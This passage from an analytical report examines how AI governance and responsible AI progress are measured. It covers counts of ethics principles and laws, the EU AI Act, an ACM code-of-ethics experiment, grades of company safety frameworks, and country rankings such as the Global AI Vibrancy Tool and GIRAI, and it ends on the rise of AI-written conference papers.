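No principle appears in every document, but five of the eleven appear in more than half. The consensus that seems to be emerging is partly a result of how broad the categories are. A document qualifies for transparency whether it contains a promise to explain individual decisions or only a promise to communicate openly. Trust has a single tag, so documents had fewer ways to qualify for it.

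The documents also differ on what the principles require. On transparency, some call for companies to disclose their source code, while others call for them to disclose the limitations of their systems or their investments in AI. On responsibility, they name developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry as the responsible party, and few define responsibility. Most of the documents that discuss trust call for people to trust AI more, but one warns against trusting it too much.

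The lender from earlier sections could meet one version of transparency by announcing on its website that it uses AI. Another version would require it to tell a rejected applicant that her postal code was the main reason. A count of documents that mention transparency includes both versions as if they agreed.

Principles can also conflict. To find out whether its model wrongly refuses more women than men, the lender needs to know which applicants are women, but a privacy principle may require it to collect as little personal data as possible. Jobin and colleagues describe a similar conflict between gathering larger, more diverse datasets to reduce bias and giving people more control over their data. The documents don't make clear which principle should take priority, so a lender that endorsed all eleven would still have to decide.

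### A pledge and the EU AI Act

Principles, guidelines and laws differ most in legal force. Suppose a lender posts a one-page pledge to use AI fairly and transparently. The pledge contains no test, deadline or penalty, and the lender can delete it at any time.

The European Union's AI Act has 113 articles. It classes most uses of AI to judge a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

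In an inventory of AI governance documents, the pledge and the Act each count as one. If 20 more lenders copied the pledge, the total would rise from 2 to 22, but nobody would have new legal duties. If the EU then repealed the Act, the running total would still be 22.

An inventory could reduce this problem by recording whether each document is binding, who enforces it and what the penalties are. AlgorithmWatch records some of this by labelling recommendations and voluntary commitments. Recording whom each document addresses would also help. Of the 84 documents in the 2019 list, 24 address the issuer's own members or employees, whom the issuer can at least discipline. Another 13 don't specify an audience.

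The EU AI Act is binding law, but it takes effect in stages, while a count by year of adoption puts the whole Act in 2024. Stanford HAI notes that its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

Documents without legal force could still work by persuading people. There is little experimental evidence on whether AI principles do this, but researchers have tested an older code, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics for computing professionals. The ACM revised the code in 2018 and says that it should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does.

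The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined starting work as a lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the backbone was the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, participants then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

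McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. These are the people who were willing to write test-evading software:

| | Shown the code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
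| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it were willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

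The control group also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement about ethics. The null result therefore doesn't show that both are useless. Participants also only reported in a questionnaire what they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline to do otherwise.

The samples were small as well. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of the control group. If the code had no effect, a single comparison would show a gap at least that large about 2.5% of the time. But the researchers made 22 comparisons, 11 for each group of participants, and the chance of at least one such gap among 22 independent comparisons is about 43%, so they were right not to treat it as a finding. Still, if a 21-point gap could be due to chance, the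 study could easily have missed a useful effect of 10 points.

Earlier experiments in other professions had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. So the ACM experiment is a good reason not to assume that a code changes behavior, but it can't show that codes in general fail.

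### Mittelstadt's objection and the case for soft principles

*Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* describes broad agreement on principles, but also criticism that principles can't deal with the practical problems of AI. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made an influential version of this criticism in 2019 by comparing AI with medicine, where a short list of principles has had some success.

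Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four supports that medicine has. The first is a common aim and a duty to the people affected, as doctors all work for the patient's health and have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. The second is professional norms, which are long established in medicine. The third is proven methods of applying principles, such as hospital ethics committees. The fourth is strong accountability, since a doctor who violates the norms can lose a license or face a lawsuit.

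The lender's engineers fit this description. Their employer wants profitable loans, the applicant is not their client, and they can't tell from the word "fairness" which of several conflicting metrics to use. If they choose badly, no professional body will stop them from working. Medicine also became safer through laws and lawsuits, which suggests that its principles alone would have done much less.

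Defenders of soft principles reply that Mittelstadt's criticism applies to principles on their own, and that many were meant to be supplemented. Lawmakers need a vocabulary and some prior agreement before they can write binding rules. In Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?*, one of the researchers behind the list of 84 warned that regions without published principles "might not be taken into account" when regulations or treaties appeared.

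There is good evidence for this in a few cases. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, and its preamble cites the seven principles in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Similarly, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) surveyed existing soft-law documents for the Council of Europe's AI committee when it was considering a legal framework. The Council, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024.

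These cases support measuring influence on law rather than counting documents. The EU guidelines came from a group appointed by the European Commission, which later proposed the Act. Governments backed the OECD's principles from the start. The 19 documents from private companies in the 2019 list had no such route into law, and there is little reason to think another 19 would have made the Act stricter.

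### Counting laws

If principles matter mainly when they lead to law, it may be better to count laws. The AI Index separately counts national laws in the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies and US state laws.

For the G20, the AI Index worked with Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks technology rules. According to Stanford HAI, an AI agent searches official websites for terms such as "algorithm" in the local language. Google's Gemini model decides whether each text is AI legislation, then extracts the passages that support the decision and details such as the text's status and aims. AI Index staff then check every law the system selected. As with the count of papers, this last step improves precision but not recall.

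In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that these countries passed no AI-related laws in 2016 and 11 in 2025. From 2016 to 2025, the United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. The method changed after the previous edition, so these figures don't continue the earlier series.

China has 1 AI law by this count, the same as Canada, Argentina and India. The count covers only bills passed into law, so it excludes the binding rules on labeling AI-generated content that Chinese regulators issued in March 2025. Countries that govern through ministries will therefore look inactive compared with those that govern through legislatures.

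The country chart also has no row for the European Union, although the EU is a member of the G20. It counts Italy's 2025 law, which complements the EU's AI Act, but not the Act itself.

The state figures are much larger. States enacted 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. California leads with 62 since 2016, and the figures for all 50 states add up to 416, so more than a third of the laws date from 2025. Growth may be slowing. The previous edition, also from Stanford HAI, lists 49 laws for 2023 and 131 for 2024, so the annual number more than doubled in 2024 and then rose by about 15% in 2025.

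Stanford HAI counts state laws with a simpler method than it uses for the G20. It searches the full text of bills for "artificial intelligence" and counts a law if the phrase is in the final version. It then adds laws that don't use the phrase but appear in a commercial tracker. Stanford HAI doesn't describe a check on how central AI is to each law. A budget act that funded one college course in artificial intelligence would match the search, just as an act devoted to chatbots would. Legislators also use the phrase far more often than they did in 2016, so some of the growth in the count may come from passing mentions.

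AI laws don't all have the same purpose. In 2025, Utah passed a law that makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are AI and bars them from sharing users' personal data. Montana passed the Right to Compute Act, which protects people's right to own and use computing resources against undue government restriction. Japan's 2025 act mainly promotes AI research and use. Each counts as one AI law. A rising total shows that legislatures are paying attention to AI, but not whether they are tightening the rules, loosening them or funding laboratories.

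Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones, and Our World in Data repeats this warning beside its chart. It also points out that each law counts once however many AI provisions it contains, so the total may understate the amount of policymaking. For example, a legislature that passes ten AI measures in one large bill adds one to the count, instead of the ten it would add by passing them separately.

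### Endorsements at summits

The AI Index also tracks which countries endorse international statements on AI. Stanford HAI found that only five countries endorsed every major initiative from 2019 to 2025: Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

Most countries never had the chance to endorse every initiative, so the low number may not reflect weak commitment. The OECD's 2019 principles were open to its members and a few partners, and some of the other initiatives came from the Group of Seven (G7). The G7's members are the five countries on the list plus the United Kingdom and the United States. If only G7 members could endorse a G7 statement, only seven countries could have endorsed every initiative, and five of them did.

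The other two, the UK and the US, dropped out at the Paris summit in February 2025, when they declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The UK objected that the statement said too little about national security, while the US refusal reflected a turn toward deregulation. A table of endorsements leaves both countries blank, so it doesn't show that their reasons differed.

Even the number of signatures at Paris is uncertain. One chapter of the 2026 edition gives 64 participants, including the European Union and the African Union Commission, and another gives 60 countries. Excluding the two organizations leaves at most 62 countries, and the small remaining difference may come from late signatures.

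A country can also endorse these statements without changing its laws, and they set no penalties for breaking them. UNESCO's readiness assessments examine national laws and institutions more directly, but most major AI-producing countries haven't taken part.

### The rules that companies say influence them

A better test of a rule is whether companies respond to it. The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders which rules influence their decisions on responsible AI. The survey covered several regions but not China.

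| Rule | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | not asked | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | not asked | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None | 17% | 12% |

The two most cited rules are binding laws with large fines. The next two are voluntary but detailed, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets the ISO standard. The OECD's principles, which are general and voluntary, are the least cited of the named rules. This ordering fits Mittelstadt's argument that principles need supporting methods and accountability.

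The most influential rule is the GDPR, a 2016 regulation that covers personal data of every kind, whether or not a company uses AI. A count of AI laws would probably leave it out, although it applies every time the lender's model processes an application.

The changes between years are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organizations reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%, but the 2025 survey added two options. In 2024, a company that followed only the NIST framework could not select it and might have chosen "none". The new options may also explain part of the fall in the OECD's share, if some respondents name only the rules that matter most to them.

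The survey also misses indirect influence. A company that complies with the AI Act is using a definition based on the OECD's, even if nobody there has read the OECD's principles. So 16% understates the principles' total effect, though it may be about right for the share of companies that consult them.

In January 2025, a new US executive order rescinded earlier AI directives and called for fewer regulatory barriers. The share of companies that cited an executive order then rose by two percentage points. Some respondents may have meant the old order and others the new one, which has nearly the opposite purpose.

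All of these are self-reports, and "influence" could mean anything from redesigning a product to forwarding a memo. They are still more informative than a count of documents, because they show which rules companies respond to and which they ignore.

### Grading company safety frameworks

The companies that build the most advanced models have also begun publishing their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks. In these, a developer describes how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries.

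The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability level at which the company would pause development, and a systematic way to look for unforeseen risks.

Counting frameworks would give each company a score of one. But when the frameworks were graded, the best scored more than four times as high as the worst, and it still met only about a third of the standard. The standard is demanding, and someone who thinks numerical risk limits are impractical for AI would grade the frameworks more generously. However, the criteria are explicit, so a critic can remove any that seem unreasonable and recalculate the scores.

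The number of frameworks is also becoming a weaker sign of companies' willingness to act. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols. Companies used to publish frameworks by choice, but a large developer may now publish one only because the law requires it.

Grades assess only what a company has written. A developer could follow a thin framework carefully or ignore a detailed one. Finding out whether it follows its framework would take evidence about its tests, release decisions and models' behavior.

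## How country rankings turn counts into scores

A composite index combines several indicators into one score, usually to rank countries. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries by their overall AI activity, and its score for responsible AI comes from the conference paper counts. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) ranks more than 130 countries using researchers' answers about laws, government programs and civil society. Both rankings depend partly on how the publisher rescales and weights the data.

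### From paper counts to a score

Building a composite index takes four steps:

1. Choose the indicators, such as responsible AI papers and AI laws.
2. Rescale them, because adding papers to laws makes no sense.
3. Give each indicator a weight.
4. Multiply each rescaled value by its weight and add the results.

The usual formula for the second step is called min-max. It gives the lowest country 0 and the highest country 1:

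rescaled value = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

If the weights sum to 1, the final score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a rescaled value and each w is its weight.

Many countries have no papers in the AI Index's count, so the minimum is zero and the rescaling formula just divides each country's count by the leader's.

| | Papers, 2024 | Rescaled | Papers, 2025 | Rescaled |
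|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 788 | 1.00 | 394 | 0.49 |
| China | 322 | 0.41 | 812 | 1.00 |

These scores are relative, so they can't show whether responsible AI research is growing. If every country doubled its output, every score would stay the same. A country's score can also fall when it publishes as much as before. If the United States had published 788 papers again in 2025, it would have scored 0.97.

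Relative scores have the advantage that errors affecting every country equally cancel out. When Stanford HAI raised both countries' 2024 figures by about a fifth between editions, China's rescaled score only moved from 0.40 to 0.41. Errors that affect countries unevenly don't cancel out, and the reversal in 2025 may come partly from a change in the data on authors' affiliations.

A large lead at the top also pushes the other countries' scores close together. In 2025, Singapore was third with 112 papers and scored 0.14, while Italy was tenth with 29 and scored 0.04. The eight countries from third to tenth place were therefore within a tenth of the scale of each other.

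### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in a country. It groups 42 indicators into eight pillars and rescales each indicator to a scale of 0 to 100. Each pillar's score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the final score is a weighted average of the pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median of their proposals.

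| Pillar | Weight (0–10) | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% |

The responsible AI pillar contains only papers. Each of the six conferences is a separate indicator, with a weight from 6 for AIES to 10 for NeurIPS. Because the tool rescales each conference's count separately, a paper at a small conference can be worth much more than one at a large conference. Suppose the leading country has 20 papers at AIES and 200 at NeurIPS. AIES makes up 13.0% of the pillar, so one more paper there adds 13.0 ÷ 20 = 0.65 points to another country's pillar score. NeurIPS makes up 21.7%, so one more paper there adds 21.7 ÷ 200 = 0.11 points, about a sixth as much.

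Fattorini and colleagues included the responsible AI pillar to underline the subject's importance and encourage researchers to develop better measures. They don't claim that papers represent a country's record on responsible AI. They gave the pillar a low weight because its data are limited and overlap with the research pillar, which already counts AI conference papers.

With this weight, a country that publishes no responsible AI papers loses at most 5.7 points out of 100. The tool's three sub-indices, which cover innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement, leave these papers out. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classifies the Vibrancy ranking as an index of AI development and adoption, and GIRAI as one of governance and responsibility. That seems right, and it makes the Vibrancy score unsuitable as a ranking of responsible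 AI.

Having a national AI strategy is a yes-or-no indicator worth 10/26 of the policy pillar, or 4.4 points of the final score. That is about the gap between France, which ranked sixth in 2023 with 22.54 points, and Singapore, which ranked tenth with 18.15. The number of AI laws passed is worth up to another 4.4 points, whether the laws restrict AI or promote it.

### The same papers at two weights

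The United States led the 2023 ranking with 70.06 points, and China was second with 40.17. To see how much the paper counts matter, suppose the two countries score 70 and 40 on everything except responsible AI, and the responsible AI pillar uses the total paper counts from the earlier table.

| | Responsible AI at 5.7% | Responsible AI at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| With 2024 papers | US 71.7, China 40.0 | US 82.0, China 40.3 |
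| With 2025 papers | US 68.8, China 43.4 | US 61.4, China 64.0 |

At Stanford's weight for responsible AI, the reversal in the paper counts cuts the American lead by about 6 points, but the United States stays first. With the same counts, China ranks first at a weight of 40%, and the two countries change places at about 37%. To reach that weight with the sliders, users would have to set responsible AI to its maximum of 10 and also halve every other pillar's weight.

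Small changes matter more lower in the ranking. Only about 9 points separated third place from tenth in 2023, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight adjustments to the weights can move countries in the middle and lower tiers. Japan, in ninth place, was 0.32 points ahead of Singapore. The responsible AI pillar has a weight of 5.7%, so that gap equals 5.6 points on the pillar, or about 45 papers if the leading country has 812. Singapore's paper count rose by 73 between the last two editions of the AI Index. If nothing else had changed, that increase would have put Singapore ahead of Japan, even if much of it came from better records of where authors work.

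### Totals or papers per person

The 2023 scores above use national totals, but users can switch to figures per person. Luxembourg then comes first with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

Dividing by population changes the 2025 paper counts just as much. Singapore, with about 6 million people, has roughly 19 responsible AI papers per million, compared with 1.2 for the United States and 0.6 for China, even though China has twice as many papers as the United States in total.

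Totals are better for judging how much research a country contributes to the world, and per-person figures are better for judging how much of its effort goes into the subject. But a few papers can greatly change the per-person figure of a very small country. Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 people, so two more papers would raise its rate by about 3 per million, an increase more than twice the size of the American rate.

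### When the recipe changes

The weights above are from November 2024. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and streamlined the indicators. According to AI Spectrum India, it cut the scoring indicators from 42 to 23 and combined education, workforce and diversity into a single "Talent" pillar.

India came third in the new ranking with a score of 21.59, behind the United States at 78.60 and China at 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. In the previous release India was fourth with 25.54, so its rank improved while its score fell. AI Spectrum India describes a bigger climb, from seventh place, perhaps because Stanford recalculated the earlier year with the new indicators. Because the ranking method changed so much, the rise is weak evidence that AI in India improved relative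 to other countries.

Stanford HAI planned another update by the end of 2026. If it includes data for 2025 and still uses the six conferences, China could overtake the United States on the responsible AI pillar, and the affiliation data used to count papers by country will matter more.

### Missing data

If a country has no figure for an indicator, Fattorini and colleagues fill the gap with the median for all countries that year. The earlier formula in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* divided by the number of indicators available for each country, which effectively excluded missing indicators from the score.

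Suppose an index has two equally weighted indicators. A country scores 80 on the first. It would score 10 on the second, but nobody has collected that data.

| Treatment of the second indicator | Final score |
|---|---|
| True value of 10 | 45 |
| Median of 30 filled in | 55 |
| Left out | 80 |

Both methods raise this country's score because it has missing data, though filling in the median raises it much less. For a country that would have scored above the median, filling in the median lowers the score.

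Fattorini and colleagues reduced the problem by giving no weight to three indicators that covered fewer than 40% of countries in 2023. They also required countries to have data for at least 70% of the indicators, averaged over three years, but exempted Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey because of their strategic importance. Saudi Arabia then reached the top ten of the policy and public engagement sub-index. Fattorini and colleagues advise caution with the results for all six countries, but readers who see only the top ten will miss this warning.

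Rankings also tend to use counts instead of better evidence because they need to cover many countries. Fattorini and colleagues considered including the percentage of businesses that use AI, which would have measured adoption directly, but the surveys covered too few countries.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

GIRAI's maker, the Global Center on AI Governance, is based in South Africa. For the first edition, published in 2024, researchers answered a long survey about the 138 countries they worked in. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) divides the subject into human rights and AI, responsible AI governance, and responsible AI capacities. Within each topic, GIRAI separately scores three kinds of evidence:

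- **Government frameworks** are laws, policies and similar documents.
- **Government actions** are programs and other steps to put commitments into practice.
- **Nonstate actors** are groups such as universities and digital rights organizations that work on the issue.

GIRAI comes much closer than a paper count to measuring what people mean by responsible AI, but it depends on judgment. Different researchers assess different countries, whereas the AI Index searches for the same keywords whatever an author's country. Reviewers check the GIRAI researchers' answers, which should reduce differences in strictness but may not remove them.

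Separate scores are more informative than a single one. Stanford HAI charts the share of countries in each region with evidence on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, one of GIRAI's topics:

| Region | Government frameworks | Government actions | Nonstate actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2% | 7% | 39% |
| Europe | 38% | 31% | 59% |
| North America | 33% | 100% | 100% |

A simple average of the three columns gives Africa 16 and Europe 43, or 2.7 times as much. Averaging only the two government columns gives Africa 4.5 and Europe 34.5, or nearly 8 times as much. These averages are illustrations, not GIRAI scores, but they show how much the gap between the regions depends on the weight given to nonstate groups.

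Country rankings have some reason to include groups that can investigate abuses and press governments to act, but these groups are sometimes active because a government is doing badly. If campaigners organize against unregulated facial recognition, their work could raise the country's score before the government changes anything.

### What a low score means

GIRAI scores are generally low. In the first edition, the Philippines scored 35.46 out of 100 and still ranked 31st of 138 countries, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 31st in AI responsibility index*. The average for Asia and Oceania was 19.80.

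Stanford HAI cautions that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a country is ignoring a problem. The country may use little AI, or its ministries may lack the staff and institutions to write AI-specific rules. Suppose two countries each score 10 on discrimination, but banks in the first hardly use AI, while most lenders in the second use credit-scoring models that no regulator examines. People in the second country face a much greater risk.

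High scores need similar caution. The United States and Canada score highest on bias and unfair discrimination, but these GIRAI scores are based on laws, oversight bodies and the work of civil society. They don't show that the lender from earlier sections treats its applicants fairly in either country.

### Old answers on a new map

The AI Index's 2026 edition, published in April, contains several world maps of GIRAI scores. GIRAI's researchers completed the survey between November 2023 and February 2024, so the newest answers were already two years old. The maps can't reflect the EU AI Act's adoption later in 2024 or the AI laws that Italy and Japan passed in 2025. Stanford HAI gives the survey dates in the text and 2024 as the source year under each map, but someone who copies a map from the 2026 report could easily assume it shows the situation in 2026.

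GIRAI's second edition appeared three months later, on July 8. It covers 135 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance says it contains over 100,000 data points and that more than 150 researchers collected and validated the evidence. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* reports that Nigeria ranked 38th overall and first in Africa. Part of the evidence for its ranking was a 2025 national strategy, which the first edition could not have included.

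The new edition's main finding is that laws, strategies and global commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect human rights (Global Center on AI Governance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*). African Wireless Comms (2026) describes a widening gap between countries with enforceable rules and those that still rely mainly on principles and voluntary frameworks. A count of AI policies would show their growth without showing this gap.

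### UNESCO's readiness assessments

In December 2022, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which examines a country's laws, technical infrastructure, education and other conditions for governing AI. It produces a report on the country's gaps, which is more useful to a ministry than a rank.

Few leading AI countries have taken part in UNESCO's assessment. The United States, China and much of Western Europe have not. The countries that have started or finished an assessment are mostly in Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South and Southeast Asia. Stanford HAI suggests that this is because UNESCO designed the method to help countries at an earlier stage of AI governance.

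Stanford HAI's map shows only whether each country's assessment is in preparation, in process or completed. This status doesn't measure readiness, because a completed assessment may have found serious gaps, and a country with strong institutions may never have asked for one.

### Why publish a ranking at all

The makers of these rankings know about many of the problems. *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Swannell) reproduces what appears to be an early description of Stanford's tool. That description calls single country rankings "notoriously tricky" and leaves the settings to the reader. In GIRAI's first report, *Responsible AI. 2024* (2024), a contributor who had also created an index compared the methods behind indexes to a "sausage factory" but considered GIRAI's method solid.

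Index makers publish rankings partly because people will argue about which country leads in AI anyway. In Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), Nestor Maslej, then the AI Index's project manager, said the tool was meant to ground those arguments "in fact". Stanford HAI also used the 2024 relaunch to call for more data. GIRAI has a more political purpose. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which describes a project supporting the second edition, says the index was meant to encourage governments to strengthen their commitments.

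Rankings attract attention. BusinessWorld made an infographic of the Philippines' place, and Media Rights Agenda reported Nigeria's rank alongside a call for a stronger framework. A government that wants to keep its place may decide what to do based on how the index awards points. Under Stanford's 2024 weights, a country gains 4.4 points for publishing its first national AI strategy but none directly for carrying it out.

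## What publication volume can and cannot show about progress

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool gives countries more points for publishing more responsible AI papers, which makes sense only if more papers mean more progress. Over several years they probably do, to some extent. But a rise of 10% or 20% in a single year could easily happen without any increase in useful research, because papers have become easier to produce and conferences now accept many more of them.

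### The case for counting papers

A paper count is good evidence of what researchers are working on. Most papers take months of work, and leading conferences accept about a quarter of submissions, so a conference paper shows more commitment than a pledge on a website.

Counts also show when researchers' attention shifts. In the language-model count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the largest subject from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, or making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. A funder with an outdated picture of the field could have noticed the change from the counts alone.

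The same data suggest that new people are entering, since most of the growth has come from outside the established safety organizations.

Low counts can point to neglected areas. Of the 2,328 safety papers, nine were about controlling untrusted models, five about "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them) and two about the welfare of AI systems. A low count doesn't prove neglect, since the work may be appearing elsewhere, but funders can use it to decide which areas to investigate.

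A more ambitious argument is that every paper is another chance of a breakthrough. Suppose each responsible AI paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a method that lenders everywhere will adopt. The chance of at least one such method would be 28% (1 − 0.999³²⁹) for the 329 papers from 2019 and 78% for the 1,521 papers from 2025. This argument works only if the chance per paper stays the same as the number of papers grows.

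### A 19% rise with no more sound papers

The AI Index's count of responsible AI papers rose by 19% between 2024 and 2025. Suppose that half of the 2024 papers hold up, meaning that other researchers who repeat the work get the same result, but only 42% of the 2025 papers do. (Both percentages are invented.)

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| Share that hold up | 50% | 42% |
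| Sound papers | 639 | 639 |
| Other papers | 639 | 882 |

The number of sound papers hasn't changed, but a lender looking for a reliable method now has 38% more unreliable papers to sort through.

In general, growth in papers cancels out when

new share = old share ÷ (1 + growth rate)

If half of the earlier papers were sound, 19% growth in the count means the sound share would have to fall below 42% (50% ÷ 1.19) before the number of sound papers declined. Offsetting the longer trend would take a much larger drop. The count grew 4.6-fold between 2019 and 2025, so if half of the 2019 papers were sound, the share would have to fall below 11%. Even if standards have slipped badly, there are probably more sound papers now than in 2019.

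For the count to track progress more closely than that, four conditions have to hold:

- The amount of work in a typical paper stays about the same.
- The share of papers that hold up stays about the same.
- Researchers publish the work that matters, in places that the count covers.
- The problem doesn't grow faster than the solutions.

Nobody publishes the share of responsible AI papers whose results can be reproduced. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 50% to 42%, at the 5% significance level, would require repeating the work in about 600 randomly chosen papers from each year. The closest evidence comes from Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher who tried to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without using the original code. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them and found no significant relationship with the year of publication. That is mildly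 reassuring about the period before 2018, but the way people write papers has changed a great deal since.

### Thinner papers and machine-written prose

The organizers of ICML no longer assume that each paper contains a consistent amount of work. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe a growing concern about "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. They write that generative AI has made the problem worse. Under their new policy, authors who submit several related papers must cite and discuss each one in the others as prior work, or risk having them all rejected.

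Slicing, or splitting one piece of research into several papers, directly raises a publication count. If researchers report a lender's scoring method in separate papers on mortgages, credit cards and car loans, the count rises by three instead of one, even though the lender still has one method.

Interpretability shows signs of the same pressure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which meets alongside the big conferences, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where single-author papers increased 13-fold in a year, now sets a yearly quota that allows two submissions from someone who writes alone and nine from someone who always works in groups of nine.

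The best measurements of AI writing come from a NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track's organizers required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. To check compliance, they used a detector from Pangram (NeurIPS, 2026). It divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each passage with an estimated probability above 75% of containing AI-generated text. The organizers also ran it on other sets of papers for comparison.

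| Papers | At least half of passages flagged | At least 90% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 2022 FAccT papers served as a control because they predate ChatGPT, and the detector flagged none of them heavily. FAccT is also one of the six conferences in the AI Index's count, and its 2025 papers look almost entirely human-written. But the comparison with NeurIPS slightly favors FAccT, because the FAccT figures cover accepted papers, while the NeurIPS figures cover submissions. The FAccT figures also predate the 2026 surge.

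The percentages depend on the detector's settings. When the organizers used shorter passages of about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. A few AI-written sentences are less likely to get a whole page flagged when passages are shorter, but at that threshold the detector missed three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written in full. The organizers decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and to request evidence that another 123 had followed the policy.

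The detector measures wording, so its results don't show who had the idea or ran the experiments. A careful researcher who writes poor English may use a language model for every paragraph. The rise is therefore good evidence that papers take less effort to write than they used to, but weaker evidence that the research has got worse.

Peer review catches some of the weak papers. At the interpretability workshop, more than 90% of the papers that the chairs singled out as the best had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged, and heavily flagged papers were much less likely to be accepted. The AI Index counts only accepted papers, so peer review partly protects its count from weak submissions. That protection weakens if reviewers also use AI to write their reviews. In 2026 the detector flagged the whole text of 17% of the workshop's reviews. For 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both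 human and AI-written reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, but higher scores would make such papers more likely to be accepted.

### Twice as many submissions in a year

Submissions to the large conferences have grown quickly. ICML (2026) reports that its main track received 24,661 papers and accepted 6,552. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107 submissions and 3,260 acceptances for the year before. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025.

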